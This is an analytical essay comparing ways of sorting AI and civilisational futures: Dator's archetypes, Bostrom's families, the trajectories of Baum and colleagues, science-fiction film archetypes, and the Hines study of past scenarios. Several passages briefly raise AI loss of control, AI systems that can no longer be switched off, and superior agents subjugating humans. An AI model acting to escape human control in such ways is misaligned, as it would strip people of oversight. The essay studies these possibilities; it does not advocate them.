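# Scenario typologies for AI takeoff and their axes

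## What is a scenario typology, and what is an axis?

A scenario typology sorts possible futures into kinds. Such typologies come from futures studies, a field that grew out of American military research in the 1950s and 1960s and reached business planning through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. Researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence. Some typologies sort futures by the familiar story they resemble, such as growth or collapse. Others sort them by a few variables, called axes, such as how fast AI improves or how many companies have the best systems.

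In AI research, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In his November 2026 commentary *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers it a realistic though unlikely possibility that humanity will pass a point of no return or "de facto lose control over the future" during 2027.

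### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one possible future, and usually the path to it, without its writer claiming that it will happen. A forecaster does make that claim, normally with a date and a probability, so that later events can count for or against it. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations' panel on climate science, makes the same distinction, calling scenarios plausible descriptions of how the future may develop and "neither predictions nor forecasts".

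The word "scenario" comes from theatre and film. Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, adopted it after Hollywood had switched to "screenplay", reportedly because it emphasised the story. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) collected 77 definitions from the scholarly literature and counted the words in them. It found more agreement than the field's complaints about "confusion" would suggest. In the shared definition, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future, driven by forces outside the planner's control, and it belongs to a set of stories that differ meaningfully from one another. However, the paper drew mainly on one school of scenario planning, which uses plausibility as its measure of rigour. Other schools work with probable or preferable futures, so the agreement may be narrower than the count suggests.

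Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a story of AI development told period by period from 2025 onward, with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They call it "one of many possible futures". Members of the same group, the AI Futures Project, also publish forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. If 2027 passes with no such slowdown and no such system, that will count against their forecast.

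The distinction between scenarios and forecasts is not strict. *AI 2027* also states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy". In November 2025 it added a note to prevent misunderstandings, clarifying that 2027 had been its modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, while its median estimates were somewhat later. If 2027 has a 15 per cent chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the mode, but there is still an 85 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence does not arrive that year. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* warns of the dangers when policymakers use fictional scenarios to predict what AI will do, and reading *AI 2027* as a plain statement about 2027 would be an example.

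Probability gives another reason to distinguish a scenario from a kind of scenario. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) describes the probability tree, in which the chance of reaching an end state is the product of the chances of every branch on the way. A story with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the steps before it, has about a 35 per cent chance of happening as told, and most published AI scenarios have many more than ten steps. A kind of scenario includes a great many stories, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Someone can therefore sensibly think a fast takeoff quite likely while thinking every particular story of one very unlikely, which is one of the better arguments for having a typology.

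### Archetypes and axes

An archetype is a pattern of change that many scenarios share. The foresight website Shaping Tomorrow describes archetypes as "narrative patterns about how the future can unfold" and lists the futurist Jim Dator's four: continued growth, collapse, disciplined society and transformation. Sorting scenarios by archetype means asking which of these patterns each one follows.

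Planners can also start from a ready-made future and explore its consequences. In incasting, a technique Bishop and colleagues include in their review, small groups read a paragraph about a rather extreme future, such as a high-tech one, and work out how it would affect law, family life, work and so on. Participants don't have to identify the uncertainties themselves, because someone has already chosen the futures for them. This is convenient, but the chosen futures may not include the one that matters.

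An axis is a variable on which scenarios differ, with at least two stated values. Suppose a ministry planning for AI asks whether AI will go from human level to far beyond it in under a year, and whether one developer will hold a clear lead over all the others. Each question is an axis with two values, yes and no, so together they give 2 × 2 = 4 scenarios.

| | One developer clearly ahead | No developer clearly ahead |
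|---|---|---|
| **Under a year** | One company has vastly superior AI before anyone can respond | Several companies get there almost together, in a hurry |
| **Not under a year** | One company pulls away over years, in plain view | Many companies improve gradually side by side |

This layout is called the two-by-two matrix. Pierre Wack created the approach at Shell in the 1970s, and Peter Schwartz popularised it in a 1991 book. By 2007 it was so standard that, according to Bishop and colleagues, most practitioners did not know about the two dozen other techniques. Each cell holds only the kernel of a scenario, which someone still has to develop into a story.

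Now the ministry adds a third question, whether people can still switch the systems off. This splits each of the four cells in two, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios. The four-cell table had grouped futures in which people can switch the systems off with futures in which they cannot. The ministry could not have seen this from the table, because a matrix shows differences only on the axes that someone has chosen.

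The number of combinations is the product of the number of values on each axis, so it grows quickly. Five axes with three values each give 243 combinations. Morphological analysis deals with this by listing them all and removing the inconsistent ones. The two-by-two matrix stays popular because four stories are about as many as workshop participants can handle, but Bishop and colleagues concede that fitting everything uncertain about the future onto two axes is "devilishly hard".

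Sorting scenarios by archetype keeps different information from sorting them by axes. *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) compares some scenarios to films, which show a path of development, and others to photographs, which show only where it ended. An archetype is closer to a film because it comes with a plot. A position on axes can be like a photograph, showing a scenario at one moment, so the position depends heavily on which moment is chosen. The two endings of *AI 2027* start from roughly the same premises, so axes that record only the premises would put both in one cell, although the authors wrote the second to show a more hopeful outcome.

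### What a good typology needs

Its categories should not overlap, they should cover all the cases, and the differences between them should matter to some decision.

Yes/no axes easily pass the overlap test if their questions have definite answers. Whether there is "a clear lead" has no definite answer until the ministry specifies how many months of lead that means. Archetypes are more likely to overlap, because a single future can contain growth for thirty years and then collapse, or growth in one country and collapse in another.

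A typology can easily cover every future. The table above does, because every future gets a yes or a no to "under a year?". But its "no" row contains both a takeoff that lasts twenty years and a world in which takeoff never happens. Van Notten and colleagues made this complaint about earlier typologies, whose categories were so broad that very different scenarios landed in the same one. They also admit that a typology that covers every kind of case has to give up detail or become unwieldy. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, advises analysing many scenarios and reporting few.

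The decision test determines which axes to keep. If the ministry would do the same things whether one developer leads or several are level, it can drop that column. The date of takeoff easily passes this test. Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than 2027 would allow, as well as plans that fail without a fallback if the crucial events take longer. Checking a plan for both faults requires at least two scenarios with different dates.

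Scenario writers seem to find this test hard to pass. Van Notten and colleagues saw many projects that claimed to offer real alternatives but were at best marginally unconventional.

A typology can also become less useful as forecasts change. Suppose someone had split AI futures by whether the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives before 2029. Kokotajlo once gave each side a 50 per cent chance. By November 2026, he and his co-authors all thought 2027 likely, which would have put most of their probability on one side. The axis still makes sense, but they would need to move the boundary for it to divide their expectations more evenly.

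### Typologies of methods

"Scenario typology" can also mean a classification of the ways people make scenarios, and this may well be the more common meaning in the futures literature. Van Notten and colleagues built one from about 70 scenario studies and tested it in detail on 18. They sort projects by why people undertake them (to explore, or to support a decision), how they work (by intuition and storytelling, or by formal models) and what the resulting scenarios contain (complex or simple webs of cause). Under these headings are 14 finer characteristics, such as long or short time scale and qualitative or quantitative data. Some of the 14 are not independent. For instance, a scenario that works backwards from a desirable future is always normative, so one of the four combinations of those two characteristics is empty. Any pair of axes can have empty combinations for the same reason.

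Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, instead classify scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", explorative ones "what can happen?", and normative ones "how can a specific target be reached?" Each type has two sub-types, which FoAM's *scenario methods* lists, and one of the predictive sub-types is the forecast. This contradicts the distinction between scenarios and forecasts drawn above. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have rejected this use of "scenario", but they adopt it because many practitioners use the word that way.

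The two meanings lead to different questions about the same text. Someone classifying methods would note that *AI 2027* reasons forward from the present and draws on trend extrapolation and wargames, while someone classifying futures would ask how fast its takeoff is and who ends up in charge. From here on, "scenario typology" means a classification of futures, and "scenario" does not include forecasts.

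### Why sort AI futures at all?

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a reprint of a 2019 survey, Avin (2024) assumes that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI. He thinks the tools are still useful because they widen the range of futures people have considered, which leaves fewer surprises, and give people a common language for discussing which futures to aim for or avoid. He uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" to describe how people focus on the utopian and dystopian extremes and neglect everything in between.

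He reviews methods ranging from novels to government inquiries, and each has some defect. Fiction writers can imagine most freely, but they have to entertain, and they tend to put AI into robot bodies because an algorithm is hard to film. Experts writing within one discipline argue carefully but predict badly. Surveys of experts record what they believe without the reasons, and all of them could be wrong in the same way. Extrapolation from data is the best-grounded method until a trend bends or breaks, but those changes are what people interested in takeoff care about.

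Avin thought that realistic role-play, in which experts and others act out a possible future together, was the most neglected tool, but that remark is now out of date. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) report on a game they had already tried in more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 players. They call the method promising based on preliminary findings, but they designed the game themselves, so their assessment is weak evidence that it teaches people anything true about AI.

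The survey's more lasting suggestion is to look at AI stories as a whole rather than judge them one at a time, and to ask which ones dominate without good reason and which get too little attention. This requires a list of the kinds of story there could be. The ministry could sort every AI scenario it can find into its eight cells and see which stay empty. Some will be empty because the combination makes no sense, and the rest because nobody has written that story yet.

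## Which typologies divide the future into growth, collapse and transformation?

Long before Avin suggested looking at AI stories as a whole, Jim Dator, a futurist in the University of Hawaii's political science department, sorted stories about the future in general into four archetypes. *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009) describes them as continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. By 2009 he had been using the four for three decades, according to *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009).

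### Dator's four futures

Like many early futurists, Dator assumed that good data and scientific models would let him predict the one true future. Instead he found many conflicting statements about the future, each of which made sense to anyone who accepted its premises, data and projections. Some writers expected new technologies to turn industrial society into a prosperous post-industrial one. Others warned just as convincingly of overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution. Still others ignored these problems and wrote about settling space or a fully automated world without work.

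He decided that nobody can accurately predict anything except narrow, near-term matters, and turned to studying images of the future, meaning people's ideas about it. He collected them from corporate and government plans, politicians' statements, the implications of laws, opinion polls, science fiction, his students, his audiences, and the last chapters of books, where authors often speculate. After considering many ways to organise these images, he sorted them into four groups.

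Continued growth is, in his words, the "official" view of all modern governments, educational systems and organisations, which exist to keep the economy growing and changing forever. It is by far the most common image, since almost every official statement about the future assumes it. He calls it renewed growth when people in a stagnating economy hold it.

People who expect collapse think that the economy cannot, and possibly should not, keep growing in a finite world. The cause may be environmental, economic or moral, or it may come from outside, like an invasion or a meteor. Collapse ends either in human extinction or in a "lower" stage of development, such as a new dark age. This category covers a very wide range of outcomes, and even more because he also applies the archetypes to single organisations and communities, which disappear every day while the rest of the world continues.

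People favour discipline for one of two reasons. Some would give up growth even if it could continue, because it destroys places and values they care about more. Others think growth is good, or at least necessary while so many people are poor, but expect cheap energy and other resources to run out. Both groups want society to organise itself around survival, fair distribution and some set of fundamental values. Dator's examples of such values include Christian charity, Hawaiian aloha and North Korea's state ideology, Juche, so discipline can be gentle or extremely harsh.

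Transformation comes from technology. His list of technologies starts with robotics and artificial intelligence, followed by genetic engineering, nanotechnology, teleportation and space settlement. Humanity takes on a new "posthuman" form on an entirely artificial Earth, and intelligent life spreads into the solar system and beyond. Someone who holds this image "anticipates and welcomes" the change, so the category includes an attitude as well as an outcome.

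Dator uses the four futures mainly in workshops much like incasting, except that participants must accept the future they receive as the world they live in ("Love it, because you can't leave it"). In August 2006 his colleagues in Hawaii set up a large room for each future at a convention centre, with props, sounds and "representatives from the future". More than 500 citizens each spent 45 minutes in one room and then 45 in another.

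The written scenarios Dator used with students at the International Space University in Strasbourg show more clearly where the boundaries between his categories lie. In the transformed future, artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work. Humans are one intelligence among many, although they are the only ones with "feelings" or a "soul". The disciplined future is a loose network of small, self-sufficient communities that follows a brief, intense dark age. Since this scenario includes a collapse, Dator evidently classifies scenarios by the state they settle into. In one of his two growth scenarios, the United States dominates the world, severely restricts individual rights at home and promotes common values derived from the Bible. A reader who knew only the definitions could easily have classified that scenario as discipline.

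### Three strong claims

The four archetypes are useful in workshops whether or not they describe anything accurately, but Dator also makes much stronger claims about them.

He claims that almost every image of the future fits one of the four archetypes, "and no more". He allows for some overlap and makes two exceptions, the "flat" image, in which the future resembles the past, and the belief that the future is unknowable or in God's hands. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, cites Robert Heilbroner's thesis that, with very few exceptions, people expected no change in their material conditions until about the beginning of the eighteenth century. If Heilbroner was right, the flat image was the usual one until then, and the four archetypes describe how people have imagined the future for only the last three hundred years or so.

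Even for those three hundred years the evidence is thin. Dator lists the sorts of text he read, but he gives no count of them and no rules that would let someone else repeat the sorting. One could test the claim by giving two people the same hundred images, having them sort separately, and seeing how often they agree and how many images they leave over. Fergnani and Song (2020), in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films*, complain that futurists widely use the four archetypes although nobody has rigorously tested whether they account for the variety of human imagination. (A university team has since tried an adapted version against history, in *Mapping archetype scenarios across the three horizons* (2024).)

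Even if Dator is right that every image of the future anyone has ever held fits into one of four groups, this would not show that every possible future does. He collects images from sources such as books and opinion polls, which can't include a future that nobody has thought of.

His claim that none of the four is best or worst is harder to accept, because he counts human extinction as a form of collapse. He points out that many people would welcome a simpler life after the end of the "economic rat-race", and that lawyers, doctors and soldiers make good livings from other people's disasters. He thinks one should always find a way to live successfully in whatever happens, but nobody could do that after extinction. The claim is still sensible as an instruction to workshop participants, because people who have decided that a future is hopeless stop thinking about it. A weaker claim is also reasonable,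 that every archetype has good and bad variants, so nobody can tell how good a future is just from its archetype.

Dator's boldest claim is that in the long run all four futures "have equal probabilities of happening", so people should consider them equally. He offers no argument for the equal probabilities, but he has a good practical reason for equal attention. Most people assume that whatever is happening now will continue, and for most of his career clients did not want to discuss collapse, until the financial crisis of 2008 made the subject almost fashionable. Giving each future the same time in a workshop corrects for this.

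Equal attention does not require equal probability, and the probabilities depend on the choice of categories. If four futures are equally probable, each gets 25 per cent. The Strasbourg exercise had five because Dator had split growth in two. If those five were equally probable, growth would get 40 per cent and transformation 20, although nothing about the world would have changed. Several of the four archetypes could also happen "in the long run", because they can follow one another in a single future.

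Bezold says the Institute for Alternative Futures, which Dator co-founded, developed its own method from Dator's. Its users write a "most likely" scenario, usually similar to continued growth, then a scenario about what could go wrong, and then one or two visionary ones. This restores the ranking by likelihood that Dator wanted to remove.

### Worldviews instead of variables

Dator distinguishes his four futures from what many other planners call alternative futures, which are high, medium and low variations around a single set of variables. His four differ "fundamentally in cosmology, epistemology, and often deontology". People who hold different images of the future disagree about how the world works, what counts as knowledge, and often what duties people have.

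Three economists who expect growth of 1, 2 and 4 per cent a year all hold the same image of the future for Dator, continued growth, because they agree that growth is the thing to forecast and that more of it is better. An advocate of discipline thinks growth is the wrong measure. She might count a year of zero growth as a success if her community had kept its land and its customs.

This is the main reason for using archetypes in place of the two-by-two matrix. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, recommends a variant with "new equilibrium" instead of discipline, and also contrasts it with the matrix. If the imaginary ministry of the previous section used economic growth as an axis, it would put a country whose economy had crashed in the same cell as one whose citizens had voted to stop growing, although the two would need very different policies.

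Still, people with incompatible worldviews share one economy, and an outsider can ask whether it is growing without holding any of those worldviews. Dator does something similar when he defines collapse by a lower stage of development. Worldviews also lack thresholds, and Dator does not say how much technological change turns continued growth into transformation, or how long a recession must last before it is a collapse. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to tell from events which of the four futures is under way, though it hardly matters in a workshop, where the organiser tells participants which future they are in.

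### Where Dator puts AI

AI belongs to transformation by definition, but the reading list at the end of Dator's paper also puts a warning about technology under collapse. Under transformation, Dator lists *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects accelerating technology to radically change human life around 2045. Under collapse, he lists "Why the future doesn't need us", in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species, and Martin Rees's *Our Final Hour*, about error, terror and environmental disaster. *Progress and Its Sustainability*, by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, is under continued growth because it discusses whether material progress can last.

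Dator classifies texts by the future their authors expect or fear, not by the technology they discuss or who wrote them. James Speth, an environmental lawyer, has one book under collapse and another under discipline. Joel Garreau appears under both discipline and transformation.

Joy and Kurzweil both took very powerful machines seriously but differed over what would become of people. So two writers could agree on every technical detail of an AI takeoff, including its date, and still describe futures that belong in different categories. "AI will transform everything" counts as transformation in Dator's sense only if the writer adds that humanity survives in some form and that this is welcome. One takeoff might also fit several categories at once, which is a serious problem for applying them to AI.

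### Bostrom's four families

Bostrom set aside futures written for entertainment or symbolic effect and asked which ones are plausible if taken literally. His diagrams plot the level of technological development as a line over time, with a band across the middle labeled "human condition". In his four families of scenarios, the line can end (extinction), go up and down within the band forever (recurrent collapse), level off inside it (plateau), or rise above it (posthumanity).

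His reasoning depends heavily on his Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Research funding and chance can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones people eventually obtain. Anyone who accepts this and expects humanity to stay near its present level has to explain what would effectively stop development.

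Humans could become extinct by dying out, or by changing so much that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom's extinction scenarios cover only dying out, within about 100,000 years, and he treats the second possibility under posthumanity. He counts superintelligent machines among the technologies that could cause extinction, but notes that they could also help to prevent other disasters. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gives a 30 per cent chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries. In 2002 Bostrom argued that nobody should put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, a category that also includes outcomes that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. He concedes that published estimates could be skewed if people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

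Bostrom gives a separate family to an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, but not to a single collapse. Every collapse in history was local, and if a global one happened and the survivors rebuilt, it would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". An endless cycle would need a cause powerful enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including the ones that saw it coming, but never powerful enough to kill everybody. Bostrom's view that such a balance is unlikely to last is convincing. His typology differs sharply here from Dator's, which counts a single crash as a collapse.

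The plateau family includes both stasis near today's level and further growth that eventually stops. Bostrom considers stasis implausible, since he calculates that growth at the rate of the previous half-century would make the world almost 50 times richer in 2100 than in 2007. He then considers what could stop development later. The laws of physics seem to permit much more advanced technology, and difficulty alone would only delay it, provided researchers can break the work into manageable steps. The remaining possibility is that humanity decides to stop developing technology.

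This is where Bostrom comes closest to discipline, and he makes it sound very hard. Enough people would have to want to stop, and their decision would have to bind every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. They could not enforce it with anything, such as mind control or total surveillance, that changed human life so much that the result counted as posthuman. Dator's disciplined society doesn't have to meet these conditions. It can be one island, over the 20 to 50 years that his workshops usually consider.

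Bostrom's posthumanity requires only one of several conditions, including a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, psychological suffering becoming rare, or a change of similar size. The category is wider than Dator's transformation because it does not require human biology to change. The change also need not be welcome. Bostrom draws one line that rises gradually into the posthuman zone and another that rises sharply, and puts both in the same family, so his categories do not separate futures by speed.

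Bostrom has no family for continued growth because, over a long enough period, economic growth must either level off or take humanity beyond the normal human condition. Dator can treat continued growth as an outcome only because his scenarios cover just a few decades.

The long view also gives a reason not to assign the scenarios equal probabilities. Extinction is permanent, so the chance that it has happened can only rise with time. Recurrent collapse and plateau become less likely with time, because both require the line to stay in the band. Suppose the line has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the band in each century, upward or downward. The chance that it is still inside is then about 37 per cent after 100 centuries and less than 1 per cent after 500.

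The calculation fails if the chance of leaving falls towards zero quickly enough. Bostrom thinks this is somewhat more likely for a plateau, because a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers might choose to keep everything as it is. A posthuman civilisation could also fall back. But if Dator's "long run" means thousands of years, his four futures would be equally probable only by coincidence.

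### Baum's trajectories

*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) defines a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the entire period in which it could exist, and describes four types. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is into the distant future. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events cause it significant harm. In a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. In an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth into the accessible parts of the cosmos.

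"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" considers the status quo unlikely to persist, especially because of long-term astronomical processes (the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable). It considers several trajectories of each of the other types possible. This agrees with Bostrom's doubts about stasis but adds little independent support, since the two works come from overlapping circles of researchers and rely on similar reasoning about very long periods.

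The types overlap more than Bostrom's families do. A civilisation that settles other star systems has presumably made radical technological breakthroughs first, and one that suffers a catastrophe this century could recover and do both. Since a trajectory covers the whole future, many trajectories will belong to three of the four types. The "catastrophe" type also includes both disasters followed by full recovery and disasters that nobody survives, a distinction on which Bostrom based his scheme. The four types are probably best read as a list of things that could dominate the long-term future.

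Baum and colleagues differ most sharply from Dator on values. They want the study of trajectories to be an ethical field as well as a scientific one. They write that some present actions may affect the long-term trajectory, and that these actions may be especially important under some ethical frameworks. Asking which actions to take would have little point if no trajectory were better than another.

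### Six archetypes from films

In *The six scenario archetypes framework*, Fergnani and Song (2020) returned to images of the future, but with a defined sample and a stated method. They analysed 140 science fiction films set in the future using grounded theory, in which researchers start without fixed categories, label what they find in the material, compare the labels and gradually merge them into broader groups. They arrived at six archetypes, which Cherryflava's *Science fiction can help us explore the future better* describes.

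In Growth & Decay, capitalism becomes even more rampant than it is today, and corporations take over policing and public infrastructure while living conditions or shared values deteriorate. Threats & New Hopes follows the plot of a disaster film, in which life is much like the present until something threatens to wipe out humanity, and governments and armies work together to stop it. In Wasteworlds, the catastrophe has already happened, and scattered tribes barter for water or oil under local tyrants. In The Powers That Be, humanity has recovered from a catastrophe, but a dictatorship controls the advanced technology and limits freedom and even emotion, ostensibly to prevent another one. In Disarray, society suffers from crime, war, poverty, infertility or disease rather than a single great change, and soldiers and police play a central role.

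The sixth is Inversion, in which a superior civilisation, agent or organism outpaces or subjugates humans, who no longer dominate the planet. Films about alien invasion are the usual example, but the superior being can also be a more subtle creator or supervisor that people had better not interfere with. The description does not mention AI, but "agent" could include it.

This is the only category in these schemes defined by humans losing their dominant place. Dator's students in Strasbourg read about a world in which humans were one intelligence among many, but he presented it as transformation and asked them to make the best of it. Bostrom knew that superintelligent machines might decide humanity's future, but in his scheme such a world would probably count as posthuman whether the machines ruled the surviving humans or served them.

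The films are hard to classify. *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system and it eventually outgrows him, is in Growth & Decay with *Blade Runner* and *Avatar*. Lee (2021) objects in *Beyond archetypes* that this category is too broad to account for what is distinctive about each film. The grouping is also unhelpful for someone interested in AI, because it puts *Her*, a story about machines overtaking people, with stories about corporate power. Cherryflava uses *Transcendence*, in which a scientist's uploaded mind becomes vastly powerful, to illustrate Threats & New Hopes. Both films seem to have been classified more by their setting than by their AI.

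Lee also notes that five of the six archetypes involve catastrophic change, and that oppressive powers and rebellious individuals appear throughout. He is surely right to attribute this to the conventions of science fiction, since film-makers need conflict and a society that benefits from a sensible policy offers little of it. None of the six includes voluntary discipline or a happy transformation. Fergnani and Song were more methodical than Dator, who may have drawn on too many kinds of text, but their source leaves out most pleasant futures.

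People don't necessarily expect the futures they can picture. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) distinguishes imagination from expectations in interviews with young adults about science fiction and AI. Archetypes from films are evidence about imagination, so the number of films in each category is not evidence of how likely that kind of future is.

### The schemes side by side

Dator rejects shared variables, but each of the four schemes has at least one axis implicit in its definitions. His own has two. Level of development separates collapse from growth and growth from transformation, while values separate discipline from the rest, since a disciplined society could be at almost any level of development. Bostrom relies almost entirely on the level of technological development, with survival as its lower limit. Baum and colleagues combine the amount of harm, the amount of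 technological change and how far civilisation spreads in space. Fergnani and Song's archetypes differ most clearly in who rules: corporations in Growth & Decay, governments and armies in Threats & New Hopes, local tyrants in Wasteworlds, a dictatorship in The Powers That Be, soldiers and police in Disarray, and something other than humans in Inversion.

The categories match only roughly because the typologies use different axes. In the table, "no category" means that a typology has no category designed for that kind of future, although a reader could usually stretch an existing one to include it.

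| Kind of future | Dator | Bostrom | Baum and colleagues | Fergnani and Song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present order continues | Continued growth | Plateau, if it lasts | Status quo | Growth & Decay |
| Society breaks down but people survive | Collapse | Recurrent collapse, if it keeps happening | Catastrophe | Wasteworlds; Disarray in milder cases |
| Humanity dies out | Collapse | Extinction | Catastrophe | No category; a danger in Threats & New Hopes |
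| Society limits itself | Discipline | Plateau, if global and permanent | No category | The Powers That Be, by force |
| Technology remakes human life | Transformation | Posthumanity | Technological transformation; often astronomical too | No category |
| Humans survive but no longer dominate | No category | No category | No category | Inversion |
| **Implicit axis** | Level of development; values | Level of technological development; survival | Harm; technological change; reach in space | Who rules |

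## How well have these categories fitted technological change, including AI?

Dator sorted images of the future, so his archetypes could accurately describe what people imagine but still be a poor guide to what happens. In *Mapping archetype scenarios across the three horizons*, the futurist Andy Hines and five colleagues compared a version of the archetypes with events. They collected old scenarios about subjects such as hotels, credit unions and the chemical industry, sorted them into four archetypes, and judged which ones each subject had since followed.

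### Archetypes as stages

Hines and his colleagues call each subject a domain and treat it as a system with a current way of doing things. Their archetypes are:

- **Baseline:** present trends continue and the current way of doing things prevails.
- **Collapse:** the system gets stuck in dysfunction, such as a recession. It does not have to be an apocalypse.
- **New equilibrium:** something challenges the system, which makes compromises to save itself. Their example is the bailing out of banks and companies in the Great Recession.
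- **Transformation:** nobody can save the old system, and one with new rules replaces it.

These are much milder than Dator's archetypes. A recession is enough to count as collapse, and transformation can be political or economic and does not require humans to become posthuman. They are also hard to separate. The Great Recession counts as a collapse, but the bailouts it led to are the standard example of a new equilibrium.

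In its client work, the team noticed that certain archetypes seemed to belong to certain periods. It used the Three Horizons framework, which the consultancy McKinsey devised and futurists later revised. The first horizon is usually the next three to five years, the second is a period of transition about ten years out, and the third is everything after that. The team hypothesized that a domain starts in baseline, passes through either collapse or new equilibrium, and ends in transformation, because a direct jump from baseline to transformation seemed too big. For example, it expected today's food system to become local and circular either gradually, perhaps through shortages and new laws, or after a collapse with extremely high food and energy prices. The transformed system then becomes the baseline for the next cycle.

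Dator's four archetypes are alternatives, and workshop participants receive one of them. In the Hines version, the archetypes are instead stages, and a single domain can go through three of them.

### Candles and horses

Hines and colleagues illustrate the sequence with two familiar stories of sudden change, which they think were actually slow.

Before the Industrial Revolution, people lit their homes with wax or tallow candles, rush lights and whale oil. People in growing cities then wanted light that was bright, steady, cheap and easy to maintain. Kerosene, gas and carbon arc lamps competed for decades, but gas needed a lot of maintenance and arc lamps were dangerous. Gas also required expensive infrastructure, which prepared the way for investment in electricity. Incandescent bulbs did not become dominant until the twentieth century, and candles were still a $3.14 billion industry in 2013.

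Cars did not replace horses directly either, because trains, steam-powered fire engines and electric streetcars each took over some of the work first. Cars also needed asphalt roads, massive government investment and a complete change in what the public thought streets were for. Horses began to be replaced in the late nineteenth century, but cars did not dominate American transport until the 1950s.

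Hines and colleagues classify both stories as baseline, then new equilibrium, then transformation. The middle label fits poorly because gas lamps and streetcars competed with candles and horses, and were not compromises meant to preserve them. In these cases "new equilibrium" means little more than "the middle part", which almost any gradual change has.

How slow a change looks also depends on when one starts counting. Hines and colleagues count from the first weak signals, which they admit "will naturally extend the timeframe". They trace Airbnb, founded in 2008, to the couchsurfing of the late 1990s, and suggest viewing its rise as a thirty-year journey with a rapid takeoff in the middle. Research on neural networks goes back to the 1940s, so by this rule AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a month and the whole transition would still count as taking eighty years. Their conclusion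 that change is "generally slower than perceived" is therefore hardly evidence against a fast takeoff, and it doesn't address how often technologies jump above their own earlier trend.

### What happened to 78 domains

The team reviewed more than 100 sets of past scenarios from the web, five foresight journals, archives, its teaching collection and Hines's own projects. It matched each scenario to an archetype and rated the fit high, medium or low. It dropped any set containing a low fit, which left 78.

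The team then judged how each domain had developed. In a set about knowledge work covering 2007 to 2020, they judged that the domain had moved from the baseline, "Virtual Teams Collaborating", to the new-equilibrium scenario, "Socially-Centric Work", and then to the transformation scenario, "Personalized Professions". Only 25 of the 78 sets had reached their end dates. For the others, the team recorded how far the domain had got.

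| Where the domain had got to | All 78 sets | The 25 that had reached their end date |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 26 (33%) | 3 (12%) |
| **Intermediate stage** | 45 (58%) | 17 (68%) |
| Collapse | 22 | 7 |
| New equilibrium | 21 | 9 |
| Halfway between the two | 2 | 1 |
| **Transformation** | 7 (9%) | 5 (20%) |

Of the seven domains that transformed, five first went through new equilibrium, one went through something between new equilibrium and collapse, and one, demand for broadband from 2012 to 2022, went straight from baseline to transformation.

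This result surprised the team. Hines writes in *Is Collapse the Most Common Pathway to Transformation* that they had all guessed collapse would be the most common route, because they thought people find the will for real change only in a crisis. Their expectations are therefore less likely to have biased the result. But the 22 domains in collapse may not have had time to move on from it, and the team wonders whether it should have labelled some of its new equilibria as collapses.

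The 78 sets provide much less evidence for an intermediate stage than their number suggests. Only the seven domains that reached transformation can show whether that stage is necessary, and six of them went through it. The exception, broadband, is perhaps the most interesting entry for anyone who wonders whether AI could skip the intermediate stage, but Hines and colleagues give little more than its dates and path. The other 71 domains have not reached transformation, so they cannot count against the hypothesis. The claim that domains start in baseline is also untested, because the method places them all there at the start.

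### How much the test can bear

The team discarded the sets that fitted badly, so the remaining 78 cannot show that the archetypes fit scenarios in general. The number of discarded sets is more informative: at least 22 out of slightly more than 100. One poor match was enough to disqualify a whole set, and most sets had several scenarios. If each scenario had a 6 per cent chance of fitting badly, independently of the others, about 22 per cent of four-scenario sets would fail. This rough estimate suggests that the great majority of scenarios fit one of the four archetypes, if a medium fit is good enough. It supports Dator's claim that almost every image of the future fits one of his archetypes fairly well, although the archetypes had changed by the time of this study.

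The judgements about what happened are a bigger problem. Hines and colleagues found no clear guidance on how to tell when a transformation is complete. They concede that others would judge some pathways differently, and hope readers will assume they "did a fair enough job". They also assume that all four archetypes are present to some degree in every domain from the start, so the analyst has to decide which one is dominant.

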